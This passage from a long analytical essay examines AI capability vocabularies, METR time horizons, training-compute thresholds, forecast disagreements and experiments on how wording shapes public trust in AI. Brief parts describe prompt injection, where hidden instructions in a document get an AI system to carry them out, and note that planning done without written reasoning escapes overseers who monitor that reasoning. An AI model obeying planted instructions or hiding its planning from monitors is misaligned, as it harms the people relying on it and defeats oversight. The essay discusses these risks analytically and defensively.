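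The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the online forum thread *Selling AI Snake Oil*, wrote that the researchers had found little evidence of the models reasoning "anywhere close to the level their makers claim". The person who replied thought this was correct but called it "a discussion on semantics". Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

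These reports were mainly about hype and the prospects for AGI. They affected views of risk indirectly, since someone who reads that machines only seem to think may well conclude that they can't outwit anyone. The experiment gives little support to that conclusion, because it showed only that certain models, working without tools, made mistakes in long sequences of moves. It didn't test whether they could find a flaw in a web browser or deceive a bank clerk.

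### Which claims are forecasts?

According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, François Chollet held that language models only match patterns they have seen before, and that even much larger ones would never be able to do the work of AI researchers. His prediction about research work is easier to check than other claims in the dispute because it concerns a specific job.

| Claim | What it predicts |
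|---|---|
| A model trained only on text has no link from words to things (Bender and Koller) | Nothing by itself |
| No such model will be able to add three and five (Bender and Koller) | Failure at a task anyone can set |
| Models only recombine text (the "parrots" argument) | Nothing, until someone says what recombination cannot produce |
| Models often misapply concepts they can define (Mancoridis and colleagues) | Mistakes that an ordinary exam would miss |
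| Reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | A steep fall in accuracy as puzzles get harder |
| Larger language models will never do AI researchers' work (Chollet) | Failure at a particular job |

The claim that a machine lacks understanding can stop being a prediction about what it will do if the meaning of "understanding" changes. Bender and Koller considered a hypothetical program that learned from separate texts in two languages, with no matched translations, and translated as well as one trained on matched pairs. They said this would seem to contradict their view, and then suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That is a legitimate way to use the word, but anyone who uses it this way can't infer from a machine's lack of understanding that it will translate badly.

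### How the forecasts have turned out

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is a new algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within limits such as a budget. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data, a kind of efficiency researchers had long sought. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the idea that any two corners of a many-dimensional shape with flat faces are connected by a reasonably short route along its edges.

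Six years earlier, GPT-2 could not add three and five. Anyone who read Bender and Koller as forecasting what chatbots would be able to do would have expected far too little. The results don't refute their principle, though, because it applied only to models trained on text alone. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn some meaning from pictures, or from computer code that comes with examples of what it should do. Developers have since trained models on images, on people's ratings of answers, and on whether their programs run.

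The "parrots" argument has a similar problem. No training text contained the solutions that Huiberts describes. If the AI found them by recombining known techniques, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues said of earlier proofs, then recombination can solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. Calling a model a parrot is therefore no reason to expect little from it.

Chollet's forecast has also fared badly. GovAI reported that AI systems were already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026. Chollet could reply that these systems are more than scaled-up language models, since they also use tools and learn by trial and error. That may be enough to defend the theory, but it would not have helped a government that had relied on the forecast to decide how soon to prepare.

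The warnings about reliability have held up better, especially for long or loosely specified work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, where part of the job is working out what the client wants. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of these projects, which means it fell short on most of them.

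These failures are quickly becoming less common, however. OpenAI's figure of 46% is up from 23% in March, and the best agent on the freelance projects scored only 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index. We would not expect such rapid improvement if the failures came from a fixed inability to understand.

### Unreliable systems can still be dangerous

Doubts about understanding have been most useful when they led someone to design a better test. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well at judging arguments until researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated. Certain words had been giving the answers away, but the added questions made those words appear equally often with each answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. Anyone who had used BERT to assess arguments because they believed it understood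 them would have found it unreliable.

Stokhof's doubts lead to a more current warning about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and an AI system that reads it carries them out. Stokhof thinks people are not vulnerable in this way because they can reflect on a request and refuse it. That overstates the contrast, since many people obey instructions in fraudulent emails. But a hospital can act on the warning, whatever its view of consciousness, by limiting what an AI system may do after reading a message from outside.

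Doubts of this kind mislead people who treat unreliability as a form of safety. A system that succeeds at a task one time in four is nearly useless to a hospital that needs the task done tonight, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each break-in attempt has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and an early failure may alert the defenders. But the attacker usually needs only one success, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi a single illegal move counts as failure.

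A lack of understanding also reduces some dangers and increases others. AI systems that can't form a good picture of the people around them are less likely to manipulate those people or escape their control, but more likely to cause accidents, because they will misread instructions and misapply rules they can recite perfectly. If Omar thinks Astra doesn't understand the hospital's network, he has a reason to pay for the monitor, even though he argued that nobody needs to guard a tool.

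## Whether capability vocabularies avoid the problem

A capability vocabulary describes AI by what it can do or bring about, without calling it intelligent. For example, Helen and Omar could ask how often Astra repairs a fault in the hospital's network within an hour, instead of arguing about whether it understands the network. Krakovna wants people to discuss catastrophic risks in roughly this way. This avoids arguments about consciousness and real understanding. But someone still has to choose the tasks, the success rate and the conditions of the test, and those choices can change the answer as much as a new definition of intelligence would.

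### What people say instead

Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Some terms, such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", describe the form a system would take. Others describe how developers would build it, how much it would change society, or which of its capabilities would be dangerous. Maas thinks terms about effects and capabilities usually suit regulators better than terms about form, because a system can do great harm without being fully general. He still finds "AGI" useful because leading companies say they are trying to build it, and the public can hardly debate that aim without naming it.

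Several alternatives to "intelligence" come up often in discussions of risk. "High-level machine intelligence" still contains the word, but surveys define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long people need to do them. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects.

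The other two are thresholds. Companies' safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as hacking at OpenAI's "Critical" level. Some laws impose duties on developers who use more than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train a model.

| Term | What it measures | Harms it bears on | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Whether machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Unemployment, loss of bargaining power | Nobody yet, as there is no list of every task | One stubborn task can delay it long after AI becomes dangerous |
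| Transformative AI | How much AI changes society | Economic upheaval, concentrated power | Economists and historians, afterwards | It is recognisable only once the change has happened |
| Time horizon | Length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes at a chosen success rate | Hacking, runaway automation of AI research | Evaluators with access to the model and the tasks | The figure varies with the success rate and the kind of task |
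| Remote Labor Index | Share of sample freelance projects done to a professional standard | Lost jobs and income | Human judges who have the project files | Freelance projects are not typical of all work |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Whether a model can do a particular harmful thing | Cyberattacks, pathogens, loss of control | Mainly the developer, and any outsiders it admits | They miss dangers that nobody listed |
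| Computation thresholds | Arithmetic operations used in training | None directly | The developer, and officials who can see its records | Better methods produce dangerous models below the line |

### Every task and every job

A large 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the choice of term can matter. Aguilera Briones reports that the researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116.

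The two milestones are almost the same. A job consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job. Both survey questions were about what machines would be able to do, not whether employers would use them. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet its forecast date was 69 years later.

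No discovery about AI separates the two answers, so the wording must account for most of the difference. Perhaps "task" makes people think of things computers already do, while "labour" makes them think of nurses, judges and plumbers. A journalist could use the same survey to report either that machines will probably overtake us by the middle of the century or that most people alive today will die before it happens. A government planning pensions or retraining would need to know that both numbers came from the same experts.

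Neither date shows when AI could become dangerous, because a model that could break into a power grid but couldn't cut hair would fall short of both milestones.

Aguilera Briones similarly points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets. Measures that produce a precise number also leave some of these things unspecified.

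### Success half the time

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then has the AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

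People often infer more from the number than that. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople widely share the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR warns against this inference. A time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, because the tasks are mostly in software, have clear criteria for success, and suit someone with no prior knowledge of the project. It also doesn't mean that the AI works for eight hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person.

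A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's February 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes, or nearly two working days, at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for some work. One of the measure's main authors notes in a list of its limitations that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time (METR, 2026). METR gives no time horizon for 99%, because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones among them. As an illustration, if the curve through GPT-5's two figures held all the way up, its time horizon at 99% would be about half a minute, but METR has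 too little data to know the curve's shape there. The 80% figure also depends partly on how the curve is fitted. A model that gets better at the longest tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon, because the same curve has to fit the results for both short and long tasks.

The success rate that matters depends on the harm. Helen would want something close to 99% before she let Astra repair the network alone. An attacker who can keep trying might be satisfied with much less than 50%. But METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so retrying would help an attacker only on the rest.

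The kind of task matters even more. According to METR's list, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model that could handle ten hours of programming could handle only 6 to 15 minutes of clicking through menus.

### Fewer tasks at the top

As models improve, METR runs out of tasks that are hard enough for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could say only that the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Many of the human times are also guesses. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

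The trend is more reliable than any one of these numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The chart is therefore more reliable for judging how quickly AI is improving at software than for judging exactly what the newest model can do.

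Even the trend needs careful reading, because a doubling isn't always the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale like a thermometer's, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, people who argue about whether progress is "exponential" may be arguing about the scale, much as others argue about the word "intelligence".

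The largest doubt is about work that a program cannot grade. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, which AI would presumably need to take over AI research.

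Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside the companies. He calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because METR had not measured these models, so Naam inferred its figures from their scores on another index. But a difference this large is unlikely to come entirely from that conversion. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which gave six leading models some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at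 the top of its capabilities index.

METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike most real work, so Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. But it doesn't show that METR measured the wrong thing. It is also a weaker reason for a bank to worry less about AI-assisted hacking, since breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks than managing a research team is.

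### One model, two scores

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the tasks. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the games from ARC Prize, depended on whether the software kept its reasoning between moves. In the standard set-up, which did not, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize ran both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up that kept the reasoning |
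|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Comparing only the two best scores leaves out the effect of a setting that the customer chooses. In the standard set-up, Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on that setting, but the setting hardly mattered when the software kept its reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

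ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard set-up is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models. The other shows how well a model can do with the tools its developer provides, which should usually matter more to a safety tester, as with Apple's puzzles. A tester who had seen only the 17.5% could have badly underestimated the model.

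Most people saw only one score for Astra, 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that score spread alongside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard set-up. The site admits it made this comparison itself. Under the same conditions, Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol, rather than the 13 times implied by those figures. OpenAI had pointed out in July that the set-up affects scores, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about Sol.

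A test can also withhold something the model normally uses. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model can't write out any reasoning first. This may be more alarming than Mythos Preview's much longer horizon of 16 hours, because overseers often look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning and would not see any planning it did without writing. The researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028.

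Astra's scores vary just as widely across tests. Despite its near-perfect score in mathematics, it got only 41.4% on AutomationBench, as the AGI Society notes. It scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in the results Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. "Astra is highly capable" is therefore almost as vague as "Astra is highly intelligent" until someone adds what it is capable of and under what conditions, though "capable" has the advantage that people expect those details.

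### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Dangerous-capability thresholds connect most directly to risk because they specify the harm. Maas prefers fixed thresholds to ones that define a "frontier" model by comparison with the best existing models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen may no longer count as a frontier model once three better models come out, but it can still help make the pathogen.

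Fixed lists have a different weakness, because they may omit dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought of. Like Krakovna's proposal, a bare list gives no reason to expect dangerous capabilities beyond those it names.

Outsiders also have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Naam, Anthropic has said that AI will soon double the pace of its progress. METR had unusually good access to the company to assess how much AI was already speeding up its research, and Newsroom America reports that it found the acceleration might be about twofold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help rival developers.

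METR was free to share its main conclusions and to list what it had to leave out. Readers can therefore tell that a competent outsider examined the evidence, but they can't judge whether METR reached the right conclusion. The missing evidence might not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Judging whether a lab is "doubling the pace of progress" also requires deciding what counts as progress, because a lab could run twice as many experiments without making discoveries twice as fast.

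### Counting computation

Computation is much easier to define. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can work out roughly how many operations a model will need before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Tests of dangerous capabilities can't tell a developer this in advance, because they can't be run until the model exists.

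Legislators count the operations used to train a model because they expect models that take more training to be more capable, not because the operations themselves are harmful. Maas calls the count "an unstable proxy" and compares it with American export controls in the 1990s, which restricted computers above a fixed speed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. Even so, the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from rivals, and may have harmed American industry.

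The old export limit came to cover machines that were no longer special. Training thresholds tend to fail in the opposite way, by missing exceptional models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. If Kaplan's count includes everything that California's does, those models fall below the state's threshold.

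*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. By this rough calculation, a model below the European threshold could in two years match one that only just exceeds California's threshold today.

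Computation is also harder for outsiders to check than it seems. Kaplan said that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on them might have wrongly believed that the law covered a model. A training threshold also doesn't account for how many copies of a model run at once, which mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face break-in.

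Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government that wants to know who could build the next leading model should track who has the computers. But the number of operations used to train a model is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Two forecasts, two decades apart

Differences in vocabulary make it hard to tell how far forecasters disagree. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors from the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later median dates, 2050 among the experts on its panel and 2047 among superforecasters.

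They were forecasting different things. The panel's milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas AI research is a single occupation. Requiring success in every occupation also makes the milestone very demanding. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that it meets the standard in all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, while the probability for at least 95 is over 99.9%. In reality the outcomes would be correlated, which makes the difference smaller, but a forecaster who took "every" literally could still give a much later date than one who ignored a few exceptions.

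However, the AI Futures Project also forecast a milestone much closer to the panel's. Its members gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Top experts are a higher standard than the 90th percentile, although "virtually all" permits exceptions that "every" does not. The two groups' dates are still about 20 years apart, and the gap would presumably be wider if the panel's dates didn't assume that its milestone will be reached this century.

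Timing may explain some of that gap. The panel answered in April and May, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its own dates much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. A panel questioned in November might also have given earlier dates, but probably not two decades earlier.

A difference in belief could easily be large enough to explain the rest. An earlier forecasting model from the AI Futures Project assumed a rate at which growth in the time horizon would speed up. According to METR's list of limitations, changing that one assumption can move the forecast arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. The milestone and the past data stay the same, and there is little evidence about which value is right.

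Nobody seems to have asked both groups both questions, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from belief. The forecasts suggest that changing the milestone matters very little to the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to go from replacing researchers to beating experts at nearly everything within about a year. The panel might put those events decades apart. If so, part of what looks like a difference in wording is a disagreement about whether automated researchers would quickly automate everything else. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different beliefs, and would remain even if both groups used the same definition.

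### Choosing terms for a decision

Helen doesn't need any of the six terms to decide how much access to give Astra. She would learn more from the trial that she and Omar planned, provided that it gives Astra the tools it would have in actual use and holds it to the success rate that patients' safety requires. A time horizon wouldn't help her decide which model to trust, though it might help her choose which ones to try.

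Dangerous-capability thresholds are the most suitable for a company or regulator deciding whether to release a model. Testers should use the strongest set-up they can find and publish it with the score, and someone outside the company should see the evidence. Testing for a few abilities the thresholds don't cover would also be sensible.

A legislature first has to decide which developers must report to it. A computation threshold is useful here because developers can apply it easily and in advance. But if the law relied on computation alone, it would cover fewer of the dangerous models as algorithms improved. The law should therefore let officials add a model that falls below the threshold but does well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and should require them to review the threshold at least once a year.

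Officials can use the trend in time horizons to estimate how long they have to prepare for automated hacking or AI research. The 50% figure is a better early warning than the 80% one because it shows abilities while they are still unreliable. A labour ministry would learn more from the Remote Labor Index, together with data on hiring and pay, since a model that fails at most freelance projects may already be replacing people in a few trades.

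The terms "high-level machine intelligence" and "transformative AI" are better suited to planning over decades, such as deciding how to fund pensions if wages shrink. Planners should ask experts about both tasks and jobs before relying on a forecast date. Neither term should be used to trigger a safeguard, because AI could do great damage before machines can do every task, and a government that waits for AI to transform society will be too late to prepare for it.

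## What experiments show about wording and public opinion

In the hospital example, Helen thought that calling Astra intelligent on a notice would make the night staff wary, while Omar feared it would make them trust Astra too much. Both predicted a framing effect, a change in people's judgment caused by wording when the facts described stay the same. Several teams have run experiments similar to the one that would settle their disagreement. Some measured how people feel about AI in general, some how much they trust a particular system, and a few how dangerous they think AI is. A word could easily affect one of these without affecting the others.

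### Ten names for a machine

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments on names, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In the first, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", and rated whatever it brought to mind on five-point scales. Participants credited "artificial intelligence" with more humanlike qualities, such as intentions and beliefs, than a "computer program" (an average of 2.39 against 1.76), and thought humans had less control over it (3.52 against 3.91). But 2.39 is below the middle of the scale, so on average participants still tended to deny that AI has these qualities. They also didn't rate "artificial intelligence" as more capable than a "computer program".

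The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of humanlike qualities and 44% in ratings of familiarity. These are large effects for a change of one or two words, but framing does not explain all of the variation. A computer is more familiar than a sophisticated statistical model, so people who rated the two differently may have been accurately describing different things.

The same participants also judged how well the machine they had read about would do 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, compared with a human. The term used for the machine made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that when people compare a machine with a human, they think of it as "not a human", whatever it is called.

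Their second experiment is a better test of framing, because the facts stayed the same. In it, 622 people read a few sentences about a worker called Chris. In one version he works in a call centre, where a system evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls. In the other he works in a factory, where the system assigns him a machine part to check. Only the name of the decision-maker varied, and some participants read that a human manager had decided. They then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7:

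| Decision-maker | Evaluating Chris's calls | Assigning Chris a part to check |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

In the call centre, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence". That is about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, and psychologists would call it a large effect. However, it is the widest gap among six labels, and only about 40 people read each version, so a repeat experiment would probably find a smaller one. In the factory, the statistical model was trusted least, so no single term reliably makes people trust a machine. Chris's job mattered more than the label. Trust in "artificial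 intelligence" was 2.46 points higher in the factory than in the call centre, about twice the widest gap between labels.

The experiment repeated part of a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who had called the system an algorithm and found that people trusted it about as much as a manager with tasks like the one in the factory. Langer and colleagues found the same when they called it a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than a manager under the other four labels. They concluded that the choice of term can determine whether a replication seems to succeed. That may be true, but one of those four labels was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so terminology can't explain why that label produced a different result with different participants.

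Labels also affected how fair people thought the decision was, but not their answers to seven questions about the fairness of the procedure. The call-centre result slightly favors Helen over Omar, since the label "artificial intelligence" made people more wary. But Chris's story gave readers no chance to rely on the system, whereas the night staff would be using Astra every day.

### Humanlike descriptions

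Critics of the AI industry often say that humanlike language leads people to trust machines too much. One of these critics, Emily Bender, who helped to popularise the "parrots" slogan, was on a team that tested the idea. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drones. For each of their 954 participants, they randomly chose which product in each pair got a humanlike description, with words like "knows", "decides" or "tells", and which got a plain one. They then asked which product the participant would trust more.

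When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the humanlike description in 51% of 4,985 choices. With so many choices, even a general preference of 55% would have shown up clearly. Some products were exceptions. People chose the humanlike description about 56% of the time for both personal assistants and recommendation systems. For drones, they chose it 43% of the time in the first of the team's two studies and about half the time in the second. Among so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, but the preference for humanlike personal assistants appeared in both studies.

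Participants' comments suggest that they paid more attention to the stakes than to the verbs. One participant preferred a product because it dealt only with hobbies, while its rival dealt with finances. Another would more readily trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans about AI, including its dangers, before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The study ran between January and May 2026, and the researchers kept the results of the 718 participants who did well enough on a reading test. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

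When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favored no effect of humanlike language on 12 of 13 measures, including views on job losses, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For the articles about language models alone, the result on losing control of AI was also inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that humanlike wording has little immediate effect on general attitudes, but weaker evidence about its effect on the fear of losing control, which is the fear most relevant to catastrophe.

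Another 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and afterwards they viewed its effect on society much more negatively. Hou and colleagues calculated that the readers' answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they hadn't. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, though some of that change may come from differences between the questions asked before and after the reading. The warnings didn't clearly change their views on losing control of AI. An article's content affected readers' views far more than whether its verbs made AI sound like a person.

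Both versions of the ordinary articles used the term "AI", so the experiment doesn't test Krakovna's advice to avoid the word "intelligence". Sessions averaged less than an hour, so the experiment also can't show how hearing for years that machines "think" may affect people.

### Attributed intelligence and advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured people's behavior as well as their opinions. They gave 410 Americans 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, and they could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

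Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups. Intelligence, which included reasoning and memory, averaged 59 out of 100, and experience, which included happiness and fear, averaged 12. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Among those who thought it felt little or nothing, each extra 10 points for intelligence was associated with taking its advice roughly 3 percentage points more often. People who credited it with more feelings took its advice slightly less often.

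People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious were not more willing to follow its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the evidence against a positive one was strong. But they did say they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments, such as Langer's and Inie's, that only ask people how much they trust a machine.

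The advice was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers, so following it did not help them on average. If the hospital's night staff behaved the same way, then, as Omar feared, those who thought Astra very intelligent would defer to it more, even on questions where it was no better than they were. But Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs without trying to change them. People may call ChatGPT intelligent because they already trust it, in which case removing the word from a notice would change nothing. A quiz about populations may also be a poor guide to how staff make decisions about patients.

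### Do people move the goalposts?

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people tended to bring up what AI still couldn't do. They wondered whether people who feel threatened by machines change their idea of what makes us human. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and holding beliefs. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second ten.

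The main test had about 800 participants. About half read an article about advances in AI, and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. The AI group rated the distinctive attributes higher than the tree group did. The researchers had also expected the AI group to rate the shared attributes lower, but it did not. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report that the effect appeared across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants.

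The experiments asked what is essential to being human, so their results don't prove that critics of AI keep redefining intelligence. A person can decide that love matters more to being human without changing their view of whether a machine is intelligent. Critics who redefine intelligence usually play down whatever the machine has just achieved, and the participants didn't do that. They also read the articles before ChatGPT became widely known, when a sense of humour still seemed beyond machines.

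*Moving the Goal Posts* found a closer parallel in art. After the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit's art forums and critics on the art site Artnet began to put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI than on ones that do. Many other things changed in those years, but an experiment found a similar pattern. Compared with people who judged only human work, people who judged an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI.

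The participants in that experiment may have been judging machines fairly. If AI makes surface polish easy to produce, a critic has good reason to look for other qualities. The experiments show that people's standards shift, but not whether the shift is defensive or sensible. The shift matters for risk only if people go on to judge danger by the new standard.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

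Critics often say that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, most of them American. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

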